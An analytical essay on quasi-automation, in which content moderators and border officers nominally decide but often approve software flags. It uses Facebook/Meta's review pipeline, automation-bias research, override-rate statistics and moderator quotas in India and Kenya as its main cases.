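# Content moderators and border officials as quasi-automated decision-makers

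## What quasi-automation means and how to recognise it

Quasi-automation is an arrangement in which a person is formally the decision-maker but has too little time, information or authority to do more than approve a machine's output. It arises mostly in jobs that handle cases in bulk. On a social media platform, software or a user flags a post, and a content moderator decides whether it stays up. At a border or in a visa office, software flags a traveller or an application, and an officer decides whether to search, admit or refuse. "Reviewer" here means either the moderator or the officer. The reviewer signs the decision, but the signature doesn't show how much judgement the reviewer exercised.

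Ben Wagner (2019) named quasi-automation in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describing the people in it as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system". His examples were drivers of partly self-driving cars, police officers who search airline passengers on a computer's suggestion, and Facebook's moderators. Scholars had already studied officials who work through screens. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described a "screen-level bureaucracy" in which fixed templates and digital decision trees had replaced much of officials' discretion.

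Wagner added a legal concern. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects when software makes them alone, and requires safeguards for them. Those rules stop applying once a person takes part, so an organisation can avoid them by having someone click "approve", even if the outcome would have been the same without the click. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, available on openparliament.ca, Wagner described an apparently automated process in which "you have three to five seconds where somebody is looking over this", and said that the purpose was to evade regulation. The evidence for that motive is thin, and the 2019 article concedes that some moderation work may remain with people because software cannot yet do it. But the definition does not depend on motive, and a backlog and a short shift can produce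 the same result even when everyone involved means well.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has since cited the term in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS reasons that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and that an organisation should presume automation where operators rely heavily on recommendations.

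### Wagner's seven criteria

Wagner proposed seven criteria for spotting quasi-automation. Most are sliding scales, with no cut-off and no weights.

1. Time. The less of it the reviewer has, the likelier quasi-automation becomes. An EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, according to a figure from the EU border agency Frontex that Wagner cites.
2. Qualification. A poorly prepared reviewer has little to set against the machine's answer. The same word can be harmless slang in one country and an insult in another, as Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, in *Inside content moderation*, point out, and a moderator who does not know the local usage cannot correct software that gets it wrong.
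3. Liability. Heavy personal liability suggests that the organisation keeps the person there to take the blame. A police officer who searches the wrong passenger on the software's suggestion answers for it personally, while the developers do not.
4. Support. The work takes concentration and can be disturbing, so a reviewer needs help to keep doing it properly. Moderators often look at graphic violence and child abuse material without counselling, the EDPS notes.
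5. Adaptation. The more the person has to fit the system, the worse the sign. Police forces use individual passenger searches to calibrate their software, so an officer may carry out a search partly to supply it with a result.
6. Access to information. The reviewer needs everything relevant to the decision. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, intended to bring a tool that summarises asylum cases into live use in January 2026, according to the Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). A caseworker who read only the summary could not notice what it had left out.
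7. Authority that the reviewer actually uses. Permission to overrule the machine is not enough; the reviewer should do so regularly. Wagner thought it highly unlikely that an officer would ignore a lead from passenger-screening software, though the basis for this was partly conversations with people who knew the field.

Liability is an odd item in this list because it relates more to why an organisation keeps a person in the process than to whether that person is thinking. Personal liability might even make a reviewer more careful, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance on machines appears to vary with accountability and other factors.

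The EDPS, following work by Sterz and colleagues, adds that reviewers must have "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to prevent harm. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but managers' targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees passed them on without proper review.

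An outsider can check most of the criteria using contracts, quotas, training records and screen layouts, but needs data on decisions to establish whether reviewers use their authority.

### Five steps from selection to checking

Moderation and border work share a sequence, whatever the software.

| Step | Content moderation | Border and visa work |
|---|---|---|
| Software selects a case | A classifier (a program that scores posts for, say, hate speech) or a count of user reports picks out a post | A risk model or database match picks out a traveller or application |
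| Software ranks it | The post takes a place in the queue | The case gets a risk rating |
| Software presents it | The moderator sees the post, often with a suspected violation | The officer sees a face, file or summary, often with a match or rating |
| A person decides | Keep, remove or pass upwards | Admit, search, grant or refuse |
| Someone checks the decision | An auditor or a second program looks at it | A supervisor or an appeal body looks at it |

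In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) pointed out that an early automated step in a multi-stage process can rule out outcomes whatever a person does later. They also noted that a process with plenty of human input overall can leave some people with none. A post that a filter blocks at upload never reaches a moderator. A traveller whom the software wrongly flags does reach an officer, who may clear them quickly, but the traveller has already been stopped.

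Ranking affects how closely a reviewer looks at each case. The clearest account comes from recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement*, by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes a case study of a hiring manager who uses a tool that scores job applicants. The manager has been trained to review every score, but studies the "green" candidates, looks at some of the "amber" ones and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions. The same person can therefore exercise real judgement over some applicants and rubber-stamp the scores of others. Visa officers who work from colour ratings or risk tiers face the same temptation, and judging the process as a whole would hide these differences between cases.

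The way a case is presented can change the reviewer's judgement. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some volunteers saw a label giving an earlier decision about the pair's identity, and their ratings shifted towards that decision. The label had the same effect whether it named a computer or a human as its source. This suggests that the problem comes partly from seeing any prior answer, whether or not a machine produced it. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* notes that the operator's whole task at automated passport gates is to validate an answer the gate has already given.

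Disagreeing with the system is usually riskier for a reviewer than agreeing with it. The EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to override the machine because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. A reviewer who follows a bad recommendation can at least point out that the system made the same mistake.

Checking reviewers' decisions should correct some of this, but it can make things worse if the checker treats the machine's label as the right answer, because every override then counts as a mistake. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. Auditors need such a log, but if reviewers don't have to give reasons for agreeing, those in a hurry have one more motive to agree. Occasional checks also can't replace review of each case. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance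 updated in March 2026, rules out ad hoc spot checks as meaningful involvement because some decisions would then get no human review at all. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences of doing so, so a low number of appeals does not necessarily mean few errors.

### Seconds per decision

Time is the easiest criterion to put a number on. The calculation is:

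seconds per decision = (working seconds in the shift − seconds of breaks) ÷ decisions made

A hypothetical moderator works an eight-hour shift (28,800 seconds), takes an hour of breaks (3,600 seconds) and makes 600 decisions. That leaves 25,200 ÷ 600 = 42 seconds per decision. The moderator has less than 42 seconds to think, because that time also includes loading the next item, looking up a rule and entering the result. At five seconds a decision, the top of the range Wagner gave the Canadian MPs, the moderator would make 5,040 decisions in the same shift.

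An average of 42 seconds per item may be plenty of time or far too little, depending on the task. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether the same photograph shows a driving offence. Suppose 540 of the moderator's 600 items are easy and 60 are hard. With the average fixed at 42 seconds, spending 15 seconds on each easy item leaves 285 seconds for each hard one, while spending 40 seconds on each easy item leaves only 60.

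The mix of easy and hard cases also changes over time. Stenzel and colleagues write that in theory software takes over most of the sorting so that people have more time for difficult decisions, but that this does not always happen in practice. If the platform automates the 540 easy items and refills the queue with hard ones, but keeps the daily benchmark (the number of decisions it expects in a shift) at 600, every hard case gets 42 seconds. The published average would stay the same. Separate timings for each type of case would show the change, as would separate timings for overrides and agreements.

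### Automation bias

A reviewer may go along with the machine because of a lack of time or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two errors that result from this bias. People overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. At a border, an officer might let through a traveller with an odd-looking document because no alert came up, or detain one whose papers clearly show that the alert is wrong.

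Experience does not reliably protect people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both novices and experts. Researchers can isolate this effect by recording a person's judgement before showing the machine's answer, then counting how often the person abandons a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces this method to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues.

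*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that time pressure made the bias worse in a task close to passport control. Findings from other tasks conflict. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time limits and another in which they relied on it less. A short decision time is therefore a reason to suspect that a job is quasi-automated, but it is not enough to show it.

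The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias, a provision that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines. But awareness helps only with faulty judgement, and quasi-automation can occur even when a person's judgement is sound. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the formal power to change a classification, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. Advisers under those managers could therefore leave a classification in place even when they saw that it was wrong.

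### What a low override rate can mean

An override is a decision that departs from the machine's flag, rating or recommendation. Wagner treats very rare overrides as a sign that the reviewer lacks agency. This is a reasonable warning sign but not proof, because a low override rate has at least three possible explanations: the machine is nearly always right, the reviewer is not checking its output, or the reviewer sees the errors and says nothing.

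Suppose software flags 1,000 posts with 90 per cent precision, so 900 flags are correct and 100 are false positives. Three moderators each review all 1,000 posts.

| Invented moderator | Overrides among the 100 false positives | Overrides among the 900 correct flags | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees errors and objects readily | 80 | 90 | 17% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Sees errors but seldom objects | 20 | 2 | 2.2% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
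| Does not look, and overrides at random | 2 | 20 | 2.2% | about 0 | 2.0 |

The quiet moderator and the absent one both have an override rate of 2.2 per cent. A flawless moderator would have had the same rate if the machine had made only 22 mistakes in 1,000, so a low rate does not show how well a moderator is reviewing. A high rate does not prove good review either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also cautions. The moderator who overrode the machine most often did so 170 times, and more than half of those overrides were wrong.

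The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard way of separating how well people tell two things apart from how willing they are to say so. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted decisions because rates of agreement cannot show where people set their threshold for accepting evidence. In the form that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives for checking tasks, H is the share of errors that the person corrects and F the share of correct items that the person wrongly changes. Then

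d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ near zero means that the person overrides good and bad flags at the same rate, which is what rubber-stamping looks like in data. A high c means reluctance to object. The quiet moderator has a healthy d′ and a high c, and for that person the remedy is more freedom to disagree; more training in spotting errors would do little.

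Better software does not solve the puzzle. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Overrides can therefore become rarer both because the software has improved and because the reviewer has stopped checking its output.

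### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Calculating H and F requires knowing which flags were wrong. Ordinary decision records do not contain this information, but there are several ways to find it.

One check is a blind second decision, in which another reviewer takes the same case without seeing the flag, the rating or the first reviewer's verdict. If blind reviewers would have cleared 10 per cent of cases and reviewers who saw the flag cleared 2 per cent, the flag or the pressure around it is reducing overrides. The first reviewer's verdict must be hidden too, given what Howard and colleagues found about labels from either source. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studies a procedure that makes independent judgement part of daily work, in which a person and an AI system judge separately and a second person decides when they differ. Two tired moderators on the same quota can still agree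 and both be wrong, so the second one needs more time than the first had.

An auditor who lacks correct answers for real cases can plant cases with a known answer and a wrong flag, then count how many the reviewer catches. The ICO lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracked participants' eyes and asked how confident they were as they supervised an AI agent on programming tasks, some of which contained a blatant or silent defect. The study separates how thorough people think they were, what they did to check, and whether they dealt with the defect. Planting errors is worth the trouble because interviews with moderators or officers can establish only the first of these.

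Errors planted to test reviewers have to be about as rare as real ones. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed 25 per cent of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. A test with a higher error rate than real work would make reviewers look more vigilant than they are.

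Neither method covers the cases that the software let through. The auditor needs a random sample of unflagged posts, travellers or applications, and a careful human judgement on each, to estimate what the system misses. The auditor can also mix the unflagged posts from this sample into the moderators' queue, unmarked, to test whether moderators treat a post's presence there as evidence against it. If they remove harmless random posts about as often as harmless flagged ones, a post's presence in the queue is influencing their decisions even when no label is on the screen.

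All of this costs money, and an organisation that already has a human signature on every decision has little reason to spend it. Green (2022) argues that policies of human oversight give governments "a false sense of security" and would shift the burden of proof to the agency. The agency would have to show, with empirical evidence, that its proposed oversight works, and could adopt the algorithm only after that justification had passed democratic review.

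## How Facebook decides which posts a reviewer sees

Facebook's reviewers see only a small fraction of what people post. Zuckerberg (2017), the company's founder, wrote that users produced billions of posts, comments and messages a day, while staff reviewed over 100 million items a month, or about 3.3 million a day. Reviewers see items flagged by software or users, in an order set by software. The company, called Meta since 2021, describes the process in short public pages. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives a fuller account in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), based on two years of discussions with six providers, including Facebook. This account is a composite, so it doesn't exactly describe any single service.

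### From upload to appeal

Suppose someone uploads a photograph with a caption that might be a threat. Software first compares the photograph with databases of known illegal or banned material, which may store digital fingerprints instead of the pictures themselves. If it finds a match, the software blocks the post without involving a reviewer. This photograph has no match, so it goes live within seconds.

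Classifiers score a post for how likely it is to break each rule. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove the post by itself when a violation is "near-certain", and it ranks the post for a person to review when a violation is less certain. If the cut-off were 0.97 (an invented figure), the system would remove a post scoring 0.98 without any human decision and add one scoring 0.60 to the review queue.

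Another user may report the post, but a person won't necessarily look at it. In an explanation of how it prioritises content for review, updated in November 2024, Meta says that if its technology can analyse a reported item, it will automatically take action "or not", so software can dismiss a complaint as well as uphold one.

If the post goes to a person, software routes it by language and subject, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. The match is not always good. In 2020, Facebook's moderators together understood more than 50 languages, but the platform supported over 100, according to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report from New York University's Stern business school. For languages they did not know, moderators relied on the company's translation software.

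The post may stay online while it awaits review, perhaps with less prominence. Christopher Gray, who became a Facebook moderator in Dublin in 2017, told Barrett that reviewers could choose "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", which put a warning over the post. Reviewers can pass hard cases to senior colleagues. According to Wagner, a second algorithm checked reviewers' decisions for consistency, while Barrett's interviewees described arguments with human quality checkers.

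Users can normally appeal when their post is removed, and on some services people who reported a post can appeal if it stays up. A few cases reach the Oversight Board, a body of outsiders that the company created and funds.

### Ranking by complaint and ranking by prediction

Wagner's 2019 article listed five factors that decided which cases Facebook put before a reviewer: how many users had complained, what they had complained about, how urgent Facebook considered the complaint, whether the media were reporting on the case, and whether the complaint came from a privileged source such as a police officer or judge. In later descriptions, Meta lists three factors: how severe the harm could be, how fast people are sharing the post (its virality), and how likely the post is to break the rules.

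The lists partly overlap. The subject and urgency of a complaint resemble severity, and the number of complaints is loosely related to virality, since a post that more people see can annoy more of them. Press coverage and privileged sources are not among Meta's three factors, though Meta may still consider them, and Ofcom notes that some providers prioritise reports from trusted organisations. Wagner's list has no citation, and the related claim that dozens of users had to complain before a person looked at a post rests on what the article calls anecdotal reports. Facebook's 2020 account contrasts its ranking with taking reports in chronological order, which is hard to reconcile with a five-factor system already being in use.

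The bigger difference is that four of Wagner's five factors concern complaints, while software can predict the likelihood of violation before anyone complains. This reflects a real change at Facebook. Zuckerberg wrote that AI was generating about a third of all reports to the review team in early 2017. According to company figures that Barrett reproduces, in the first quarter of 2020 software found 88.8 per cent of the hate speech that Facebook removed or covered, and 15.6 per cent of the bullying and harassment, before any user reported it. Meta says that reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, too many of which were about trivial or plainly harmless posts.

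Meta names its factors without giving their weights. One simple way to combine them would be to multiply the probability of a violation by its severity and by the expected number of views:

| Invented post | Probability | Severity (1 to 10) | Expected views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible call to violence, spreading fast | 0.2 | 10 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Probable insult | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 | 900 |
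| Probable threat to one person, in a small group | 0.7 | 8 | 50 | 280 |

A reviewer with time for two posts would never see the threat, although it is serious and probably real. Different weights would put it in front of the reviewer, but another post would then go unreviewed. Ofcom says that while human capacity is limited, platforms may have to choose between protecting many people from mildly harmful posts and protecting fewer people from very harmful ones.

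Ranking posts by how likely they are to break the rules also affects what a reviewer expects. If most posts near the front of the queue break the rules, a tired reviewer has some reason to assume that the next one does too. Automatic removal counteracts this by taking out the posts that the software scores as most likely to break them. This leaves the uncertain posts, where a person's decision is most likely to change the outcome.

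### What selection takes from the reviewer

Reviewers decide whether a post stays up, but they do not choose which posts they see. Ofcom notes that moderators usually see only posts that a classifier or a user has flagged. If a classifier misses a new slur and nobody reports it, a reviewer who would recognise it at once cannot act on it. Reviewers also cannot reopen a complaint that software has closed.

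When Barrett was writing, a policy team of more than 100 people under Monika Bickert, a Facebook vice president, wrote and amended the rules that reviewers apply. Bickert said that the rules were meant to remove as much discretion as possible from reviewers, because specific rules were the only practical way to treat billions of posts consistently. This is a serious argument, since users in Manila and Madrid should get the same answer about the same picture. But a reviewer who follows a specific rule correctly can still produce a bad result. In 2016 Facebook took down the Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing an explosion in Vietnam. After a public outcry, the company restored it and created an exception for newsworthy material, which no individual reviewer could have done.

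Limits on discretion also make mistakes hard to explain. In one Oversight Board case, two reviewers had wrongly removed a post under the rules on dangerous individuals and organisations, missing the exception for posts that report on them. Meta told the Board that it preferred reviewers not to infer what a user intended, and that it removed posts whose intent was unclear. It could not explain why both reviewers had made the mistake, and said that moderators did not have to record their reasons. Without a record, an auditor cannot tell whether a reviewer misread the post or trusted the flag.

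As a group, reviewers have some influence over which posts are selected. Meta uses every decision they make to train its technology, so thousands of similar decisions can change which posts the classifiers select later. No single reviewer controls this, and any change comes too late to affect the post under review. By Wagner's criteria, a Facebook reviewer therefore has formal authority over single posts, very little over the rules and almost none over the queue. This narrow role amounts to rubber-stamping only if the reviewer also lacks the time or freedom to disagree with a flag.

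### Three million items and 15,000 reviewers

Barrett's report offers a well-known estimate of the workload. Users and AI systems reported more than three million items a day on Facebook, 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, and reviewers were wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Assuming seven working hours a day after breaks (25,200 seconds):

- 3,000,000 ÷ 15,000 = 200 items per reviewer per day
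- 25,200 ÷ 200 = 126 seconds per item
- 3,000,000 × 0.10 = 300,000 errors a day, or 20 per reviewer

Two minutes per item sounds fairly comfortable, but the inputs come from different years. Barrett's endnote derives the three million from Zuckerberg's statement of February 2017 that staff reviewed over 100 million items a month. The 15,000 reviewers are from 2020. Facebook had only 4,500 moderators in 2016, by Barrett's own account, and did not announce its next large expansion until May 2017. In November 2018 Zuckerberg gave a lower daily figure, "more than two million", in a note that the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) holds among its emails. Changing the inputs changes the answer a good deal:

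| Items a day | Reviewers | Items each | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 15,000, all working every day | 200 | 126 |
| 3 million | 15,000, each working five days in seven | 280 | 90 |
| 2 million (2018) | 15,000, all working every day | 133 | 189 |
| 3.3 million (2017) | 4,500, all working every day | 741 | 34 |

Only the last row pairs a workload with the number of staff from roughly the same period. Its result is close to the 30 to 60 seconds per item and 600 to 800 items a shift that Gray remembered from Dublin. Gray is one former moderator, and Facebook told Barrett that its contractors did not enforce quotas. Still, the similarity suggests that the two-minute average understates the time pressure in 2017, when Facebook had far fewer reviewers.

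Zuckerberg wrote in a 2018 note, in the Dutch Ministry of Health file, that review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten "depending on the type of content". Barrett leaves out that qualification and applies 10 per cent to everything, so the true number of errors could have been higher or lower than 300,000. At two million items a day, the same rate gives 200,000. Both totals are historical and don't measure Meta's errors in 2026.

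Even a correct average error rate could hide a much higher rate on hard posts. Suppose 180 of a reviewer's 200 items are easy and 20 are hard, and the reviewer gets 9 of the easy ones (5 per cent) and 11 of the hard ones (55 per cent) wrong. The overall error rate is then only 10 per cent. Contested posts can have much higher error rates. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 posts, most of them apparent hate speech that moderators had left up, and Facebook admitted to mistakes on 22. ProPublica had chosen the posts from readers' complaints, so they were not a random sample.

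The average also gives a post with three viewers the same weight as one with three million. Like a low override rate, it does not show whether reviewers judged the posts or just approved the flags.

### Are the reviewers there for show?

Wagner argued that reviewers had little control and that Facebook kept them partly to suggest that people, both its users and its staff, had some control over what happened. The simpler explanation is that software could not do the work. If that is right, the number of reviewers should fall as classifiers improve, whereas if Facebook kept them for show, it should keep a visible human workforce even after software can replace it.

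In March 2020 the pandemic sent thousands of moderators home, and Facebook relied more heavily on automation. Zuckerberg predicted more wrongful removals, and a system set up to stop profiteering soon flagged posts by volunteers who were sewing masks for doctors and nurses. Accuracy should hardly have suffered if the moderators had only been approving what the software had already decided. Facebook also gave the most sensitive material, including posts about suicide and child exploitation, to its own full-time employees, evidently because it thought human judgement made a difference there.

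Some of the company's public statements fit Wagner's explanation better. According to VentureBeat, a Facebook product manager told reporters in 2020 that all violations "still receive some substantial human review". This is hard to reconcile with a system that removed near-certain violations without human review. But the fact that Facebook described its reviewers in a reassuring way does not show that it employed them to provide reassurance.

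In January 2025 Meta changed its automated detection to focus on illegal content and severe violations, and relied more on users to report lesser ones before it acted, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). For lesser violations, this moved the system back towards the one Wagner had described, in which a complaint comes first. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the same quarter of 2025, and action against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million. Meta loosened some of its speech rules at the same time, so the change in detection does not explain the whole fall.

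Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, but its judgement may not have improved. If a company removes 50 posts instead of 100 and a tenth of the removals are wrong both times, its mistakes fall from ten to five. The January changes suggest that Meta did not trust its classifiers with minor violations, which favours the simpler explanation. But they are a weak test, because they mainly changed what Meta looked for and reveal little about why it employed reviewers.

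In 2025 the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona, citing the end of its contract with Meta. A minority union has since asked a court to cancel the layoffs, alleging that they were retaliation for workers exercising their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. The layoffs are therefore not clear evidence that machines had become able to do the moderators' work.

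Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that over the next few years it would bring in more advanced AI systems, once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that Meta had been testing tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Meta said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much banned sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

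*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that about half of content review was already automated by June. The 90 per cent in its title should refer to workload, not staff. According to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), the Financial Times had reported a plan to give AI more than 90 per cent of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (MediaPost, 2026) describes requests for human review going to language models instead. In those cases AI makes the reviewer's decision as well as choosing the posts.

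This is hard to explain if Facebook kept its contracted reviewers mainly for appearances. It said publicly that it would use fewer of them because software could do parts of the job better. It also gave up any legal protection that token human approval might have provided.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether the software is better than human reviewers. In November 2026 employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees also said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans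 on average and found 10 per cent more violations.

Making 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers is a much smaller gain than the 60 per cent reduction Meta reported for sexual solicitation, so the software may be only slightly better than people in other categories, and may be worse in some. The employees and the company could both be right, since the average can improve while results in a particular language get worse.

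Meta regularly estimates the precision of its enforcement from samples of everything it has acted on, but the figures do not separate mistakes made by software from those made by reviewers. They also leave out harmful posts that nobody removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put precision in that quarter above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave figures of about 91 and 92 per cent respectively for the end of June 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives between those dates.

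The simpler explanation fits the record better than Wagner's. But if the employees are right that Meta began cutting reviewers before software could match them in every language, a wish to save money would explain the cuts more easily than either theory. Wagner's claim could still hold for the reviewers who remain. Meta says that people "will remain at the center" of its approach, and under either explanation it would keep them for appeals, where mistakes are serious and a human presence is most reassuring. An auditor would need to know how long those reviewers spend on an appeal and how often they reverse the software's decisions to tell the two explanations apart. Employees told the Guardian that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected, even when they know someone at Meta.

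## Quotas, pay and psychological harm in outsourced moderation

Platforms typically pay contractors to review posts. Most of what outsiders know about the pace and conditions of the work comes from interviews and court papers. Two groups are especially well documented. Moderators in India described a daily benchmark that left them about 19 seconds per item. Moderators who worked in Nairobi until 2023 are suing Meta and its contractors over psychological harm and dismissal.

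### Nineteen seconds per item in India

*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on in-depth interviews with 16 commercial moderators in India. It analyses their decisions as "sensemaking", the process by which people work out what an unclear situation means and what to do about it. Chatterjee also used screen sharing to see how moderators chose what to work on. The posts they reviewed came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, and an algorithm or a user had flagged each one.

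*Judgement call* (University of Queensland, 2025) reports that the moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift and spent 15 to 20 seconds on each. Completing 1,500 items in that time allows an average of 19.2 seconds per item without breaks, or 16.8 seconds with an hour of breaks. A moderator who met the target and took normal breaks must therefore have worked nearer the lower end of the range.

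This is well below the 30 to 60 seconds that Christopher Gray remembered from moderating for Facebook in Dublin, but several times the three to five seconds that Wagner described to Canadian MPs. *Within and Without*, a separate Weizenbaum Institute study in India based on 38 interviews with moderators, contracting companies, trade unions and others, also reports that moderators often had to decide within a few seconds. This suggests that the pace was not unique to Chatterjee's 16 interviewees.

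Moderators coped by doing whatever took the least time. Chatterjee saw them pick the items they could assess quickly and leave the complex ones outstanding. Whether moderators can do this depends on the platform, since Facebook's software sets the order of its queue. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps, while de-ranking it (leaving it online but less visible) took four. Moderators were therefore more likely to remove posts they could have de-ranked.

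De-ranking a post takes two more steps than removing it. If each step takes two seconds (an invented figure), removal uses four of the moderator's 19 seconds per item and de-ranking uses eight. A moderator who de-ranks 200 posts in a shift therefore spends 800 more seconds clicking than one who removes them, enough time to review about 42 more items. The screen layout and the benchmark together make removal the easier choice, even though nobody has told the moderator to remove too much.

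Chatterjee also reports that moderators were more likely to use automated tools to remove flagged words or phrases, because this was quicker than assessing the post independently. This comes close to quasi-automation, because a moderator who deletes whatever the software has marked is barely making a judgement. Avoiding the four-step option still involves a judgement, though a distorted one.

Sixteen interviews can show that these shortcuts exist and why people take them, but not how common they are across the industry or how many wrong decisions result. Moderators also have a reason to blame the workload for their mistakes, though screen sharing meant that Chatterjee did not have to rely entirely on what they said. A platform could check in an afternoon whether the number of steps affects moderators' choices by counting clicks and comparing how often they remove and de-rank similar posts.

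The moderators had little chance of getting the benchmark changed. They were poorly paid and briefly trained, and many were new graduates who hoped the job would lead to a better one in the technology industry. Chatterjee thought they were unlikely to complain while other work was scarce.

### How contractors score accuracy

Contractors also set an accuracy target, because a moderator could meet any speed target by clicking at random. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), an article by the Indian study's researchers reposted by Glass Wings, puts the accuracy target at 95 per cent or more. A moderator who reviews 1,500 items in a shift can therefore make at most 75 errors.

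Most posts have no established correct decision, so in practice a moderator's accuracy usually means how often an auditor or second reviewer, checking a sample of decisions, agrees with them. A moderator quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* described receiving a quality report every day.

The fullest recent description of the scoring is AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), which draws on a confidential survey of workers but doesn't say how many answered. Contractors scored workers on measures including tasks per hour, decision speed, idle time, accuracy and errors. The scores influenced shifts, bonuses, contract renewals and discipline. Vivian (a pseudonym), a former worker, said that disagreeing with an automated quality assessment could itself affect bonuses and job security. In her workplace,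 software supplied at least some of the second opinions that a moderator had to match.

Scoring moderators by how often they agree with an auditor can reward them for guessing the answer the auditor expects. Suppose an auditor checks 100 decisions, of which 90 are easy and undisputed. The other ten concern posts containing a slur used jokingly among friends. The rules, properly read, allow eight of these posts and ban two, but the auditor is in a hurry and would remove seven, including the two banned ones.

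| Invented moderator | Matches on the ten hard posts | Accuracy score | Decisions that are right under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own reading and keeps all ten | 3 | 93% | 98 of 100 |
| Guesses what the auditor wants and removes all ten | 7 | 97% | 92 of 100 |

The first moderator misses the 95 per cent target and may lose a bonus, even though the second, who meets it, makes four times as many mistakes.

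This result depends on the auditor being wrong. If the auditor removed only the two banned posts, the first moderator would score 98 per cent and the second 92, so the better reading of the rules would earn the higher score. Agreement scoring is also useful, because users want similar posts to get similar treatment, and new moderators learn the rules partly by finding out what auditors expect. It causes problems when auditors make predictable mistakes, which is likely to happen on ambiguous posts, where the platform has most to gain from a moderator's own judgement.

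Moderators have the same reason to follow the software's flag if they know that auditors tend to follow it.

Aman (also a pseudonym), a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, told AlgorithmWatch that during the war there, the system began to flag very ambiguous material, in which hate speech was difficult to tell from news reporting. Reviewers still had to answer yes or no instantly, and Aman said this reduced their scores and bonuses. The scores took no account of difficulty and workers had little opportunity to appeal against them, so a moderator who expected to lose money on every disputed post had good reason to stop disputing them.

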